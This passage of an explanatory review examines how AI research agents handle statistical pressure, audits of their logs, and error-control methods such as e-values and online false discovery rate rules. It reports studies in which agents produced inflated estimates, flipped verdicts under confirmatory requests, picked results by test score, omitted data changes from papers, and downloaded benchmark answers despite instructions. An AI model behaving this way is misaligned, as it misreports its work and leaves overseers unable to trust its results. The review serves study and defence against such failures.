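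Several differences in design could explain the conflict. Alizadeh and colleagues compared an anti-immigration prompt with a neutral one, while Miao and colleagues compared two opposing prompts, which should produce a wider gap. Alizadeh and colleagues also averaged all the models in a run, so their estimates would not show bias in choosing a single model. Miao and colleagues made every agent complete ten rounds, and their gap was close to zero in the first round.

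The prompts differed too. Miao and colleagues say theirs stated only a belief, but it also described the scientist as approaching analysis from this perspective and trusting their own judgement about which findings were credible, and each round began with a reminder of that perspective. Neither experiment varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most. A passing mention of the user's politics may do little harm compared with a long search with repeated reminders.

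### When the user wants a result

Users can also ask for the result they want. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) argues that reliable analysis needs both competence and the integrity to withstand pressure. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (February 2026), Asher and colleagues at Stanford tested this integrity by having the two agents analyse data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect, while gradually increasing the pressure to find a significant effect.

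*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports that agents' estimates remained stable under ordinary prompts, and that the agents refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. But when a prompt presented the same search as a legitimate part of statistical reporting, the agents systematically tried many models and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was greater in studies whose design left more choices open. An agent's refusal of a direct request therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will respond when the request is presented as legitimate.

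Running many models can be legitimate, and the Agentic Bootstrap depends on it. The practice is misleading when the user keeps only the most favourable result.

Pressure can also change an agent's conclusion even when its estimates change little. In another part of their experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents to try different defensible approaches and select the results that best fit the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. The table compares this confirmatory request with a neutral one.

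| Agent and request | Estimates that were significantly negative | Runs that declared support |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, confirmatory | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, confirmatory | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates shifted slightly, possibly by chance, but its verdicts almost reversed. An overseer who checked only the estimates would have seen little wrong. Human researchers' conclusions can also fail to match their results. Among the 73 original teams, the share of tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

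Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's reversal to missing decision rules. A decision rule states in advance what would count as support, for example that at least four of six estimates must be negative and significant. Such a rule appeared in 11 of the 20 plans written for the neutral request, but in only 8 of the 20 written for the confirmatory request. In at least 10 of the 12 confirmatory runs without a rule, Claude Code declared support.

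This explanation is incomplete, because 18 runs declared support in total, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must have done so. With the neutral request, none of the 11 runs with a rule declared support. Some agents changed the rule afterwards or chose a looser one, and only 2 of the 20 confirmatory conclusions quoted a rule set in advance. Writing down a decision rule gives little protection if the same agent decides whether to apply it.

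To test reporting separately from analysis, Balani and Panda gave a language model a fixed summary of statistical results and asked what the results showed. The summary described a real effect, an apparent effect that failed a check for a confounding factor, convincing evidence of no effect, or a study too small to tell. The request was neutral, called for honesty, told the model to be brutally critical, or told it to look hard for anything significant. They collected 30 responses for each combination of summary and request, and a second language model judged whether each response's main conclusion was wrong.

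| What the data showed | Neutral | Honest | Critical | Seeking significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| Confounded effect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Convincing null | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Study too small to tell | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

Balani and Panda emphasise the 97% and 100% combinations, but these account for only 59 of about 88 wrong conclusions. Another 21 came from critical requests about the study that was too small. Most responses in the 100% combination described an inconclusive study as good evidence of no effect, rather than claiming the significant effect that the user wanted.

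The tone of responses changed more often than their conclusions. When the data convincingly showed no effect, a request to look for significance changed the tone of 90% of the responses but did not change any of their conclusions. These figures rely on a single AI judge whose labels were sometimes inconsistent. When the request was critical and the effect was real, the judge marked 97% of responses as having the wrong conclusion and 100% as differing only in tone, although a response cannot be both.

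The model's errors about the real effect still show a risk of guarding against spurious patterns by demanding harsh criticism. The model cast doubt on the finding by citing the sample size or the similarity of the effects across different tasks, but it didn't invent a null result. It had been told to look only for weaknesses, so an overseer who gives an agent such an instruction can expect objections whether or not the finding is real.

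## What an auditor sees in the paper and in the logs

In Miao and colleagues' study, reviewers passed most of the opposing analyses, but they saw only the one model that each agent had chosen. They would have seen the other 99 models in a trace log, which records everything an agent tried, including what it did not report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how much such a record helps. They looked for bad research practices in two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which run machine-learning experiments and write them up as complete papers. Then they had an AI auditor look for the same practices, using either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

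### An invented task

Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They train a program on the training set and compare versions of it on the validation set. The test set is a holdout, which they should use only at the end to estimate how well the chosen version will do on new data, and never to choose between versions.

Luo and colleagues invented a puzzle so that the task could not have appeared in the training data of the language models behind the two systems. On a well-known dataset, a high score might come from memory, and a system might pick the dataset because it is popular rather than because it is easy. Each item in the puzzle is a row of symbols in four shapes and four colours, and a hidden rule determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". For example, a rule might require exactly three triangles, a red symbol in fourth place and an even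 number of squares. Because they wrote the rules and generated the rows, they knew how hard each dataset was and what score an honest method could reach.

### Choosing by the test score

Both systems try several experiments and use an automatic scoring step, called a reward function, to decide which one to develop or report. Agent Laboratory gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1, while The AI Scientist v2 compares the candidates and picks one. In both, this step has access to the test scores.

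To find out whether the test scores affected which result a system chose, Luo and colleagues selected five candidate results from each of 20 research projects. The five ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate had the worst test score and the worst had the best. They left the training and validation scores unchanged, so a system that ignored the test scores would have made the same choices as before. Each system chose ten times from each set of five with the true scores and ten times with the reversed ones, which gave 200 choices of each kind.

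| Candidate's rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, true scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, true scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

With the true scores, The AI Scientist v2 never picked the candidate with the worst training and validation scores. When that candidate had the best test score, the system picked it 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory picked the worst candidate 1% of the time with the true scores and 10% after the change, but it still most often picked the candidate with the best training and validation scores.

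The reversed sets are artificial. In ordinary projects the three scores mostly agree, and a method that does badly in validation but very well on the test should make a researcher suspect a mistake. The usual harm is an inflated score rather than an absurd choice of method. Suppose five methods are all truly 70% accurate and a researcher scores each on 1,000 test items. Chance typically moves a score by about 1.4 percentage points, so the best of the five will average about 71.7%, and the best of 100 would average 73.6%. The gain is smaller if the methods tend to fail on the same items or if the test set is larger. On the 10,000 test items that Luo and colleagues provided, the best of five would gain only about half a point, but the systems did not always use all the data they received.

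### Data the papers did not mention

Luo and colleagues found the missing data while testing whether the systems looked at the test answers. They secretly flipped the labels of 20% or 30% of the validation and test items, and in half the runs they did the same to the training items. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would still get the flipped items wrong, so it should score about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had seen the answers.

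Researchers found no peeking in 20 runs of each system. Yet The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit five times, including three scores of 100%. The logs and code explained these scores by showing that the system had often used only part of the data or made up its own dataset. Agent Laboratory did each of these once. Its run on partial data scored 71.0% against a limit of 70%, and its run on synthetic data scored 66.0%, too low to raise suspicion. Neither run's paper disclosed the change, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes left it out too.

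They also found no sign that either system deliberately chose flattering measures of success. They defined two equally reasonable versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours, and flipped labels so that one version came out lower. When the prompt listed the shape version first, Agent Laboratory reported only that version in all 20 runs, including the ten where it was lower. When the prompt listed the colour version first, Agent Laboratory reported both in 17 runs and only the shape version in the other three. The shape version was higher in those three, but three runs are too few to rule out chance. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither version in 16 of its 40 runs and used another measure instead.

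The order of a list also influenced which datasets Agent Laboratory used. When Luo and colleagues gave it a list of 20, shuffled each time, and asked for four, 82% of its selections were the first four on the list. Choosing this way is careless, but it does not favour any particular result. More worryingly, The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest of five difficulty levels 47% of the time when it could see the best previous score on each dataset, compared with 18% when it had no information about earlier results.

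### The same projects with and without their logs

For the audit, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects for each of four flaws, half with the flaw and half without. The auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to answer yes or no and give its evidence.

| Flaw | Paper alone: flaws caught | Paper alone: false alarms | With logs and code: flaws caught | With logs and code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
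| Unsuitable choice of datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Use of test data in training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Average | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

Given only the paper, the auditor was right 51% of the time, about chance, and it flagged sound papers almost as often as flawed ones. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. For selection by test score, the logs and code doubled the share of flaws it caught and hardly changed the false alarms, but it still missed a third of the cases. Luo and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻⁷ for all four flaws. Their published rates imply a p-value nearer 0.002 for the choice of datasets, which is still good evidence of an improvement.

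Some of the improvement comes from how Luo and colleagues built the test. The systems rarely or never misused test data or measures on their own, so the researchers planted these flaws. To plant misuse of test data, they changed a project's code so that the training set included the test set, then edited the logs to match. An auditor with only the paper may have had no sign of this flaw, which is the one the logs and code helped most to detect. The result for selection by test score is probably more realistic, because the systems did this on their own. The experiment also cannot separate the value of the logs from that of the code, because the auditor received both or neither.

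### What a flag is worth

Half of the projects in the audit had the flaw in question, but an overseer will usually face a smaller share. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 submitted papers are flawed. With logs and code, the auditor flags 78 of them, along with 30% of the 900 sound papers, which is another 270. Only 78 of the 348 flagged papers, or about 22%, are really flawed. In general, if π is the share of papers with the flaw, t the share of flaws caught and f the rate of false alarms, the share of flags that are correct is

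πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

A flag therefore raises the probability of a flaw from 10% to 22%, and a pass lowers it to about 3%. When the auditor sees only the paper, a flag raises the probability to just 10.5%. For half of the flags to be correct, the auditor would need a false-alarm rate below 9% while catching as many flaws as before.

These rates are for one flaw at a time. If a paper with none of the four flaws goes through all four checks, and the checks err independently, the chance that it passes them all is 0.58 × 0.78 × 0.71 × 0.73 = 0.23. The auditor would wrongly flag the other 77% at least once. Unless the overseer adjusts for the number of checks, each added check makes a false flag more likely, just as each added statistical test makes a false positive more likely for a researcher.

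Somebody then has to investigate the flags. *An analysis of AI-generated content* (2026) reports that submissions to one research workshop rose from 143 to 801 in two years. If a tenth of 801 papers had a given flaw, the auditor would flag about 279 papers, and about 216 of those would be sound. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) reports that evaluators spent hours tracing one odd result from The AI Scientist through code and logs by hand, which took nearly as much effort as the original research would have. At three hours each, investigating 279 flags would take more than 800 hours.

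### Newer agents and newer auditors

The language models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, but current agents still report results selectively. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time, and the highest rate among the four was 98%. The request encourages agents to search for a significant result, so these figures don't apply to neutral instructions.

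The reassuring result about peeking has not held for agents with internet access. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) had several research agents predict how mutations affect proteins. They excluded one agent, Kosmos, because it had retrieved the benchmark's answers from the internet. Their own system, DiscoveryAgent, had also downloaded test data despite an instruction not to. An auditing agent found the download in the records and identified the round in which it happened. The researchers then went back to a state saved before the download, blocked the relevant web addresses and reran the later rounds.

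Auditors have become much better at some tasks. In another experiment, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's report on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of altered claims caught, up to a maximum of 1. An auditor running GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.965 with the full records and 0.268 with only the report. The lower score means it missed more than two-thirds of the altered claims.

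Detecting altered claims is easier than catching selective reporting, because each altered claim contradicts something in the records. When an agent reports its best result out of a hundred, every number in the paper can match the log. One of the alterations was closer to selective reporting. A coding agent's report had warned that the agent used the same validation data both to choose a model and to evaluate it, and the researchers deleted the warning. All three audits missed the deletion, although the evidence was in the logs, scattered across separate experiments.

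Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper written from DiscoveryAgent's work. The four who had only the paper and code found an average of 0.25 errors each, while the four who also had the full records and an auditing agent found 3.5. The groups were tiny, however, and the gain could have come from the records, the auditing agent or both.

False alarms remain a problem when the auditor has to judge whether a method is right. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had GPT-5.6-Terra check scientific code against a written description of what it should do. In a single reading, the model flagged 62% of the defective programs and 20% of the correct ones. If one program in ten were defective, 26% of its flags would be correct, barely better than in the older study. Counting a program as flagged if the model flagged it in any of eight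 readings raised the rates to 73% and 36%, and only 18% of flags would be correct at the same defect rate. The results were better for datasets, where an automatic rule-checker and the model together caught 112 of 140 faulty ones and flagged only 2.9% of the clean ones. If one dataset in ten were faulty, about three-quarters of those flags would be correct.

Dong also read the flags on supposedly clean reports and datasets and found that some pointed to real, unintended defects. The older study's 30% false alarm rate may be overstated for the same reason, since it depends on people having correctly labelled the sound projects.

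### What a log leaves out

An audit of the logs can find only what was recorded. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, says that a typical system keeps no record of the comparisons it discarded. Even a complete log contains only the analysis paths the agent took, but calculating the m-value also requires the paths it could have taken.

A log can also match a false report exactly. Dong tested a program that traces every number in a report to its source. It flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their results file or log, but none of the 25 in which the report, results file and log all contained the same wrong result. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, presumably because it could assess whether a result made sense. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) similarly notes that a log can faithfully record an experiment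 on a biased benchmark. It also recommends marking which entries the system made during the run and which it reconstructed afterwards, when it already had the result.

Better records do not remove every mismatch. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, built a system that links each claim to its sources, code and experiments. When they audited its work in three fields, between 3.6% and 16.7% of the links they checked had an unresolved mismatch. The three systems they compared it with did worse.

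An agent's own account of its choices is even weaker evidence. Gunsilius and colleagues reran agents on random parts of a dataset to see whether they would choose the same analysis again. On the immigration and welfare data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An auditor who read only the log of the original run would have seen the restraint but not the dependence on the result, which became visible only when the researchers compared many runs.

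### Rules that ask for logs

Luo and colleagues recommended that journals and conferences require the logs and code of AI-generated research. Many existing rules ask only for a description of how authors used AI. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, from a leading machine-learning conference, requires a section disclosing whether AI proposed hypotheses, designed experiments or interpreted results, but does not ask for logs. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, a standard for medical journals, also asks authors to describe their use of AI. NeurIPS (2026) required that its position papers, which argue for a point of view, be written by people.

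Such a description may reveal little about how researchers selected their analyses. UC OSPO Network's *Who Did the Thinking* reviewed 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which analyses it had suggested or which of those the researchers had rejected.

Conferences for AI-written research have gone somewhat further. Agents4Science, held in October 2025, required two checklists, one on research methods and the other on how much of the work AI had done. Its *Paper Submissions* page also lists the results of an AI audit of the submitted code. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' account, describes a submission that Gemini 2.5 Pro praised as "technically flawless". A human reviewer noticed that the results did not cover all three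 datasets, and suspected that the experiments were unfinished or that "only the positive results were cherry-picked". The reviewer could not tell which from the paper, but a log of the experiments might have shown which. CAISc 2026, a similar conference, asks authors in its *Call For Papers* to document "related AI use artifacts", which could include logs but does not clearly require them.

JMIR Publications, a medical journal publisher, comes closer to what Luo and colleagues wanted. It asks authors to keep complete prompts and responses, and to submit all the AI conversations they used in preparing a manuscript as an appendix. This is meant to show readers how much of the text AI generated, so the conversations may not include the code an agent ran or the output of its failed experiments. Authors also decide which conversations count. Someone who ran an agent ten times and wrote up the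 best run could submit only that run's full transcript, reasoning that the other nine played no part in the manuscript.

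## Error control built into the agent's search

An overseer who audits an agent's logs can find selective reporting only after the search is over. Several research groups have built systems that limit false claims during the search. The Bonferroni correction is hard to use then because it requires knowing the number of tests in advance, and an agent may decide after each result whether to run another.

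### One hypothesis, several tests

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system for testing hypotheses stated in ordinary language. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists can refute hypotheses but never prove them.

One hypothesis tested with POPPER was that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use to signal to one another. No single dataset can settle this, so a design agent derives a consequence that the available data can test. For example, ZAP70's activity might rise and fall with that of related genes across the body's tissues, and the null hypothesis is that it does not. Another language model assesses how relevant each proposed test is to the main hypothesis and discards weak proposals. An execution agent then writes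 the code, runs the test and returns a p-value. POPPER adds this to the evidence so far and either stops or continues with another test.

Ordinary p-values do not allow this freedom to stop or continue. Simmons and colleagues' simulated researchers made more false findings when they could add data after a disappointing first test, and an agent can keep going for much longer. POPPER therefore converts each p-value into an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Large e-values are evidence against the null hypothesis. One simple conversion is

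e = 1/(2√p)

If the null hypothesis is true, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the e-value 1/(2√p) averages exactly 1. Multiplying the evidence so far by a new e-value updates it. A p-value of 0.25 gives an e-value of 1, which leaves the evidence unchanged, while a p-value of 1 gives 0.5, which halves it.

Each test is like a bet against the null hypothesis. A gambler starts with $1 and stakes everything on each test, and the e-value is the factor by which the money grows or shrinks. If the null hypothesis is true, every bet is fair or worse, so the gambler's money averages at most $1 no matter when they stop. A gambler who plans to stop at $20 therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of getting there, because a higher chance would push the average above $1. In the same way, an agent that claims a discovery when the product of its e-values reaches 20 will make a false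 claim at most 5% of the time, even if it checks the product after every test. For an error rate α, the threshold is 1/α.

Suppose three tests give p-values of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.02. The e-values are 2.5, 5 and about 3.5. Their product is 12.5 after two tests, which is below the required 20, so the agent continues. After the third test, the product is about 44, which is above 20. The drawback is that a single test can reach 20 only if its p-value is 0.000625 or less.

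For ZAP70, Huang and colleagues accepted a 10% error rate, so the threshold was 10. A test for physical interactions between proteins gave p = 1 and halved the evidence to 0.5. The comparison across tissues gave p = 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The next test produced no p-value, and one on rare genetic variants gave p = 0.00047, for a final product of 30.8. (That total implies that the failed test also halved the evidence.)

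### How often POPPER was wrong

To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of their datasets, which removed any real relationships. They used hypotheses from published research in six fields and hypotheses about genes that regulate the immune proteins interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma. The table compares POPPER with three alternatives at a target error rate of 10%.

| Method | False positives: six fields | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma | Real effects found: six fields | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
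|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% | 61.0% | 89.7% | 71.7% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method in place of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% | 74.1% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| One coding agent, no error control | 7.8% | 0% | 0% | 38.3% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, assumes that the tests are independent and that the decision to stop testing didn't depend on the results. It found more real effects than POPPER but produced two to three times as many false claims. POPPER's false-claim rate of 10.3% is slightly above the target, but within the variation between repeated runs.

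The rate of false claims also depended on the language model. With Claude Haiku 3.5, POPPER made false claims about 78% of the shuffled interleukin-2 hypotheses, compared with 3.1% for OpenAI's o1. Both used the same formula, so the difference must come from how well the models designed, ran and interpreted the tests.

Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians each tested two of the interleukin-2 hypotheses. Their error rate and power (the share of real effects they found) were close to POPPER's, but POPPER was 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. The comparison of error rates is weak because only nine of the 18 tasks had no real effect. Even if the experts' true error rate were 25%, they would have about a 30% chance of making at most one mistake in nine tasks.

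### Tests chosen after looking at the data

The 5% or 10% guarantee depends on conditions that an agent can easily break. One condition is that if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every individual test is also true. In one false positive, the design agent proposed testing whether genetic variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead tested whether they affect RAB39A's own activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. The result was highly significant but irrelevant to interleukin-2. Fa and Culjak see POPPER as evidence that agents can scrutinise claims as well as produce them, but they point to this case and note that the system works entirely on existing databases.

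Each e-value must also average at most 1 given everything the agent already knows. This condition fails if the agent picks its tests after looking at the data. Suppose it looks at 20 independent comparisons, none of which reflects a real effect, and formally tests only the one with the smallest p-value. The e-value will average about 4 instead of 1. If the agent does this three times with fresh comparisons, the product of the three e-values will exceed 20 more than half the time, instead of at most 5% of the time.

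To prevent this, POPPER's design agent sees the names and descriptions of the tables and columns, along with earlier results, but not the data it has yet to test. The execution agent, however, inspects the data before choosing a statistical test and may revise the analysis after seeing a result, which is another case of Gelman and Loken's φ(y). The proof does not cover this, although the measured error rates suggest that it did little harm in these experiments. The proof also assumes that the language model's training was independent of the data, which is doubtful for public databases because a model may have read papers about their contents.

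### From one hypothesis to many

POPPER's error rate applies to each hypothesis separately. If an overseer gives POPPER 1,000 false hypotheses, a 10% error rate allows it to accept about 100 of them. Huang and colleagues warn about this and suggest controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted hypotheses that are false.

Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure does this for a set of p-values. It sorts m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth with a limit of kα/m. It then finds the largest k for which the p-value is within its limit, and accepts the first k results. Here it is with five p-values and a target of 5%:

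| k | p-value | Limit | Within limit? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.02 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.03 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.04 | no | no |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | no | no |

The procedure accepts three results, including the second, whose p-value is above its own limit. It accepts all three because, if all five effects were absent, an average of 5 × 0.03 = 0.15 p-values would fall below 0.03, and 0.15 is 5% of the three results accepted. A Bonferroni correction would accept only the first result.

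This requires all the p-values at once, but an agent that builds each hypothesis on earlier findings must judge each one as it arrives. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) points out that an error allowance cannot always be divided among all the hypotheses when their number is unknown. Online methods instead treat the allowance as a budget. In *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*, Javanmard and Montanari (2015) describe an earlier version by Foster and Stine, in which testing draws on the budget and every discovery adds to it.

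Javanmard and Montanari's own rule, LORD, sets the threshold for test t at

αₜ = γₜW₀ + (α − W₀) × Σ γₜ₋ₛ

Here W₀ is the starting budget, the sum runs over the times s of earlier discoveries, and the γ's are decreasing weights that add up to 1. In *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, Sargsyan (2025) works through five ways to improve a program that classifies wines, with a target of 5% and a starting budget of 0.005.

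| Test | p-value | Threshold | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | yes |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | no |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | yes |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | no |
| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | no |

The first two weights are 0.0535 and 0.0116, so after the discovery in test 1, the threshold for test 2 is 0.0116 × 0.005 + 0.045 × 0.0535 = 0.00247, about nine times the first threshold. The threshold falls again after test 2 yields no discovery.

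The order of the tests matters. A p-value of 0.001 would have counted as a discovery in second or fourth place but not in third. Testing the most promising ideas first helps, provided the agent ranks them without looking at the test data. After many tests in a row without a discovery, the thresholds become so low that the agent may miss real effects. A later method, SAFFRON, uses none of its error budget on tests whose p-values fall below a preset limit. According to the review *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022), SAFFRON can make more discoveries than an improved version of LORD when real effects are strong and fairly common.

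The usual proofs for these methods assume that the p-values of false hypotheses are independent. The 2021 paper extends the proofs to cases where tests close together in the sequence are positively related, but an agent that keeps returning to one dataset may create more complicated relationships between tests.

### Code that charges for every test

An agent that forgets to update its budget, or decides that a test was only exploratory, loses the guarantee. Sargsyan addresses this in the program that runs the agent. A single function carries out the test, calculates the threshold, gives the verdict and updates the budget. The programming language's type system rejects any program that skips a step.

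In Sargsyan's design, the language model writes only the code that tries to improve the classifier, and this code receives only exploration data. A fixed program then loads a separate holdout for each hypothesis and runs a fixed statistical test. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, testing each at the 0.05 level gave a false discovery rate of 41%, while the design kept it near 1%. The target was 5%, so the design was stricter than necessary and probably missed some real effects.

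Sargsyan also used a computer to check a proof of the underlying theorem. The proof covers a slightly weaker measure when thresholds depend on earlier discoveries, as LORD's do. This measure is based on the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of all discoveries.

The model's code could still get around the design by opening a holdout file directly. Sargsyan built a sandbox without those files, and code running inside it could not read them even when given the exact path. But the released system does not yet use the sandbox when it runs an agent. A sandbox also cannot hide public data, such as the wine dataset, which comes with a widely used software library.

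### A holdout that lasts longer

Testing each hypothesis on its own holdout quickly uses up a dataset, but reusing one holdout gradually reveals its contents. Suppose an overseer holds back 1,000 letters, half of them by women, and tells an agent how accurately any rule it submits predicts the writer's sex. The agent submits 100 meaningless rules, such as whether the seventeenth letter is a vowel. By chance, most score a point or two above or below 50%, and the best will probably score about 54%.

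The agent can raise its holdout score by reversing every rule that scored below 50% and taking a majority vote of all 100. The vote will be right about 60% of the time on the holdout, but only half the time on new letters. Although the agent never saw the holdout letters, it used the 100 scores to fit chance patterns in them.

Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a reusable holdout that limits what each answer reveals about the holdout data. The agent can use the training set freely. When it submits a rule, a program called Thresholdout scores the rule on both the training set and the holdout. If the two scores are close, the agent receives only the training score, which reveals very little about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, which also contains noise, the agent receives the holdout score with random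 noise added. The program can give only a fixed number of these noisy holdout scores. The method relies on differential privacy, a technique for adding enough noise that an answer hardly depends on any one record.

With Thresholdout, the agent would mostly receive training scores for its 100 rules, so the vote would fit the training set instead of the holdout. It might score 60% on the training set and 50% on the holdout. Because of that gap, Thresholdout would return a score near 50%, and the agent would learn that its rule had failed. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), from the same line of research, mentions a related method for machine-learning competition leaderboards, where entrants can submit many times.

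The reusable holdout can still give only a fixed number of noisy answers, and it cannot help with texts the agent's language model has already processed.

### When one finding becomes the basis for the next

In automated model development, an agent proposes a change to the current model, tests it, and keeps the new version if it seems better. Later proposals start from that version, so one false success can misdirect the rest of the search. *Evidence-Gated Research* (Guo, 2026) requires the agent to finalize each new version before seeing the evidence used to judge it. The version must then beat the current model in every setting the researcher listed beforehand, such as clean images and blurred ones.

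The system calculates an e-value for each setting and uses the smallest. If the values are 60, 45 and 3, the overall evidence is 3. This is valid because the e-value averages at most 1 in any setting where the new version brings no real improvement, and the smallest value can't exceed that setting's e-value. An online rule then sets the threshold for adoption, which generally rises with the number of versions tried and falls with each success.

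Guo simulated a search in which some changes improved results on development data but worsened them on a separate audit set. When the system tested versions only on development data, 62% of its adoptions were false, meaning that the adopted version did not improve results on both. Its statistics were correct for the development data, but it did not test whether versions also improved results on the audit set. Guo's gated systems made no false adoptions in 5,000 simulated searches, but even the best of them adopted only 25% of the versions that were truly better in both settings.

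Another simulation, in which no version was a real improvement, measured the harm from choosing a version after seeing the evidence. A version chosen beforehand passed a threshold of 20 in 0.05% of trials. When the system used the evidence to choose the best of 64 versions and then judged that version on the same evidence, the rate rose to 3.8%. Judging the chosen version on fresh evidence lowered it to 0.06%. An agent can therefore use results to choose its next idea, as long as it tests the idea on new data.

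E-values also fail if the observations are less independent than they look. When Guo treated near-identical observations as separate evidence, a useless version passed 73% of the time, compared with 1.3% when Guo counted each cluster of them once. The immigration survey has the same risk because many of its respondents share each immigration figure. All these results come from simulations, and Guo's other tests used small benchmarks such as images of handwritten digits.

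### Agents that choose the wrong test

An error budget is of little use if the p-values are wrong. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cancer dataset in which a few extreme values create an apparent link between the number of mutations and tumour purity. GPT-5.4 noticed the outliers but fitted a straight line anyway and reported a significant link. A rank-based test, which limits the influence of extreme values, found no significant link.

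To measure such mistakes, they built P-Bench, a set of 425 problems from economics, biology and medicine. Each problem gives the agent a question and a dataset but no statistical method. The table reports how often an agent reached the reference verdict at the 0.05 level, and how often its p-value was also close to the reference p-value. If the reference p-value were 0.04, a p-value from about 0.011 to 0.05 would count as close.

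| Agent | Easy: right verdict | Easy: p-value also close | Hard: right verdict | Hard: p-value also close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Fisher-R1, 14 billion parameters | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

The score of 58.3% on the hard problems is poor, since tossing a coin would give the right verdict half the time. These problems include some with damaged data and some that need specialised methods. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and newer models may do better.

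Fisher-R1 is a much smaller model that the team trained on simulated datasets, first with worked analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and then with reinforcement learning. 90% of the reward depended on how close the model's p-value was to the correct one. This is useful because an agent rewarded only for its verdict can be right by luck. Fisher-R1 did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on the hard problems but was worse at reaching the right verdict on the easy ones.

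The stricter score probably understates how often the agents' work was acceptable, because the benchmark compares each p-value with that of a single reference analysis. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that several methods may be defensible for one problem. P-Bench also tests one hypothesis at a time, so a high score would not show that an agent can correct for the many hypotheses it tests in a long search.

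### Searching for the behaviour of AI models

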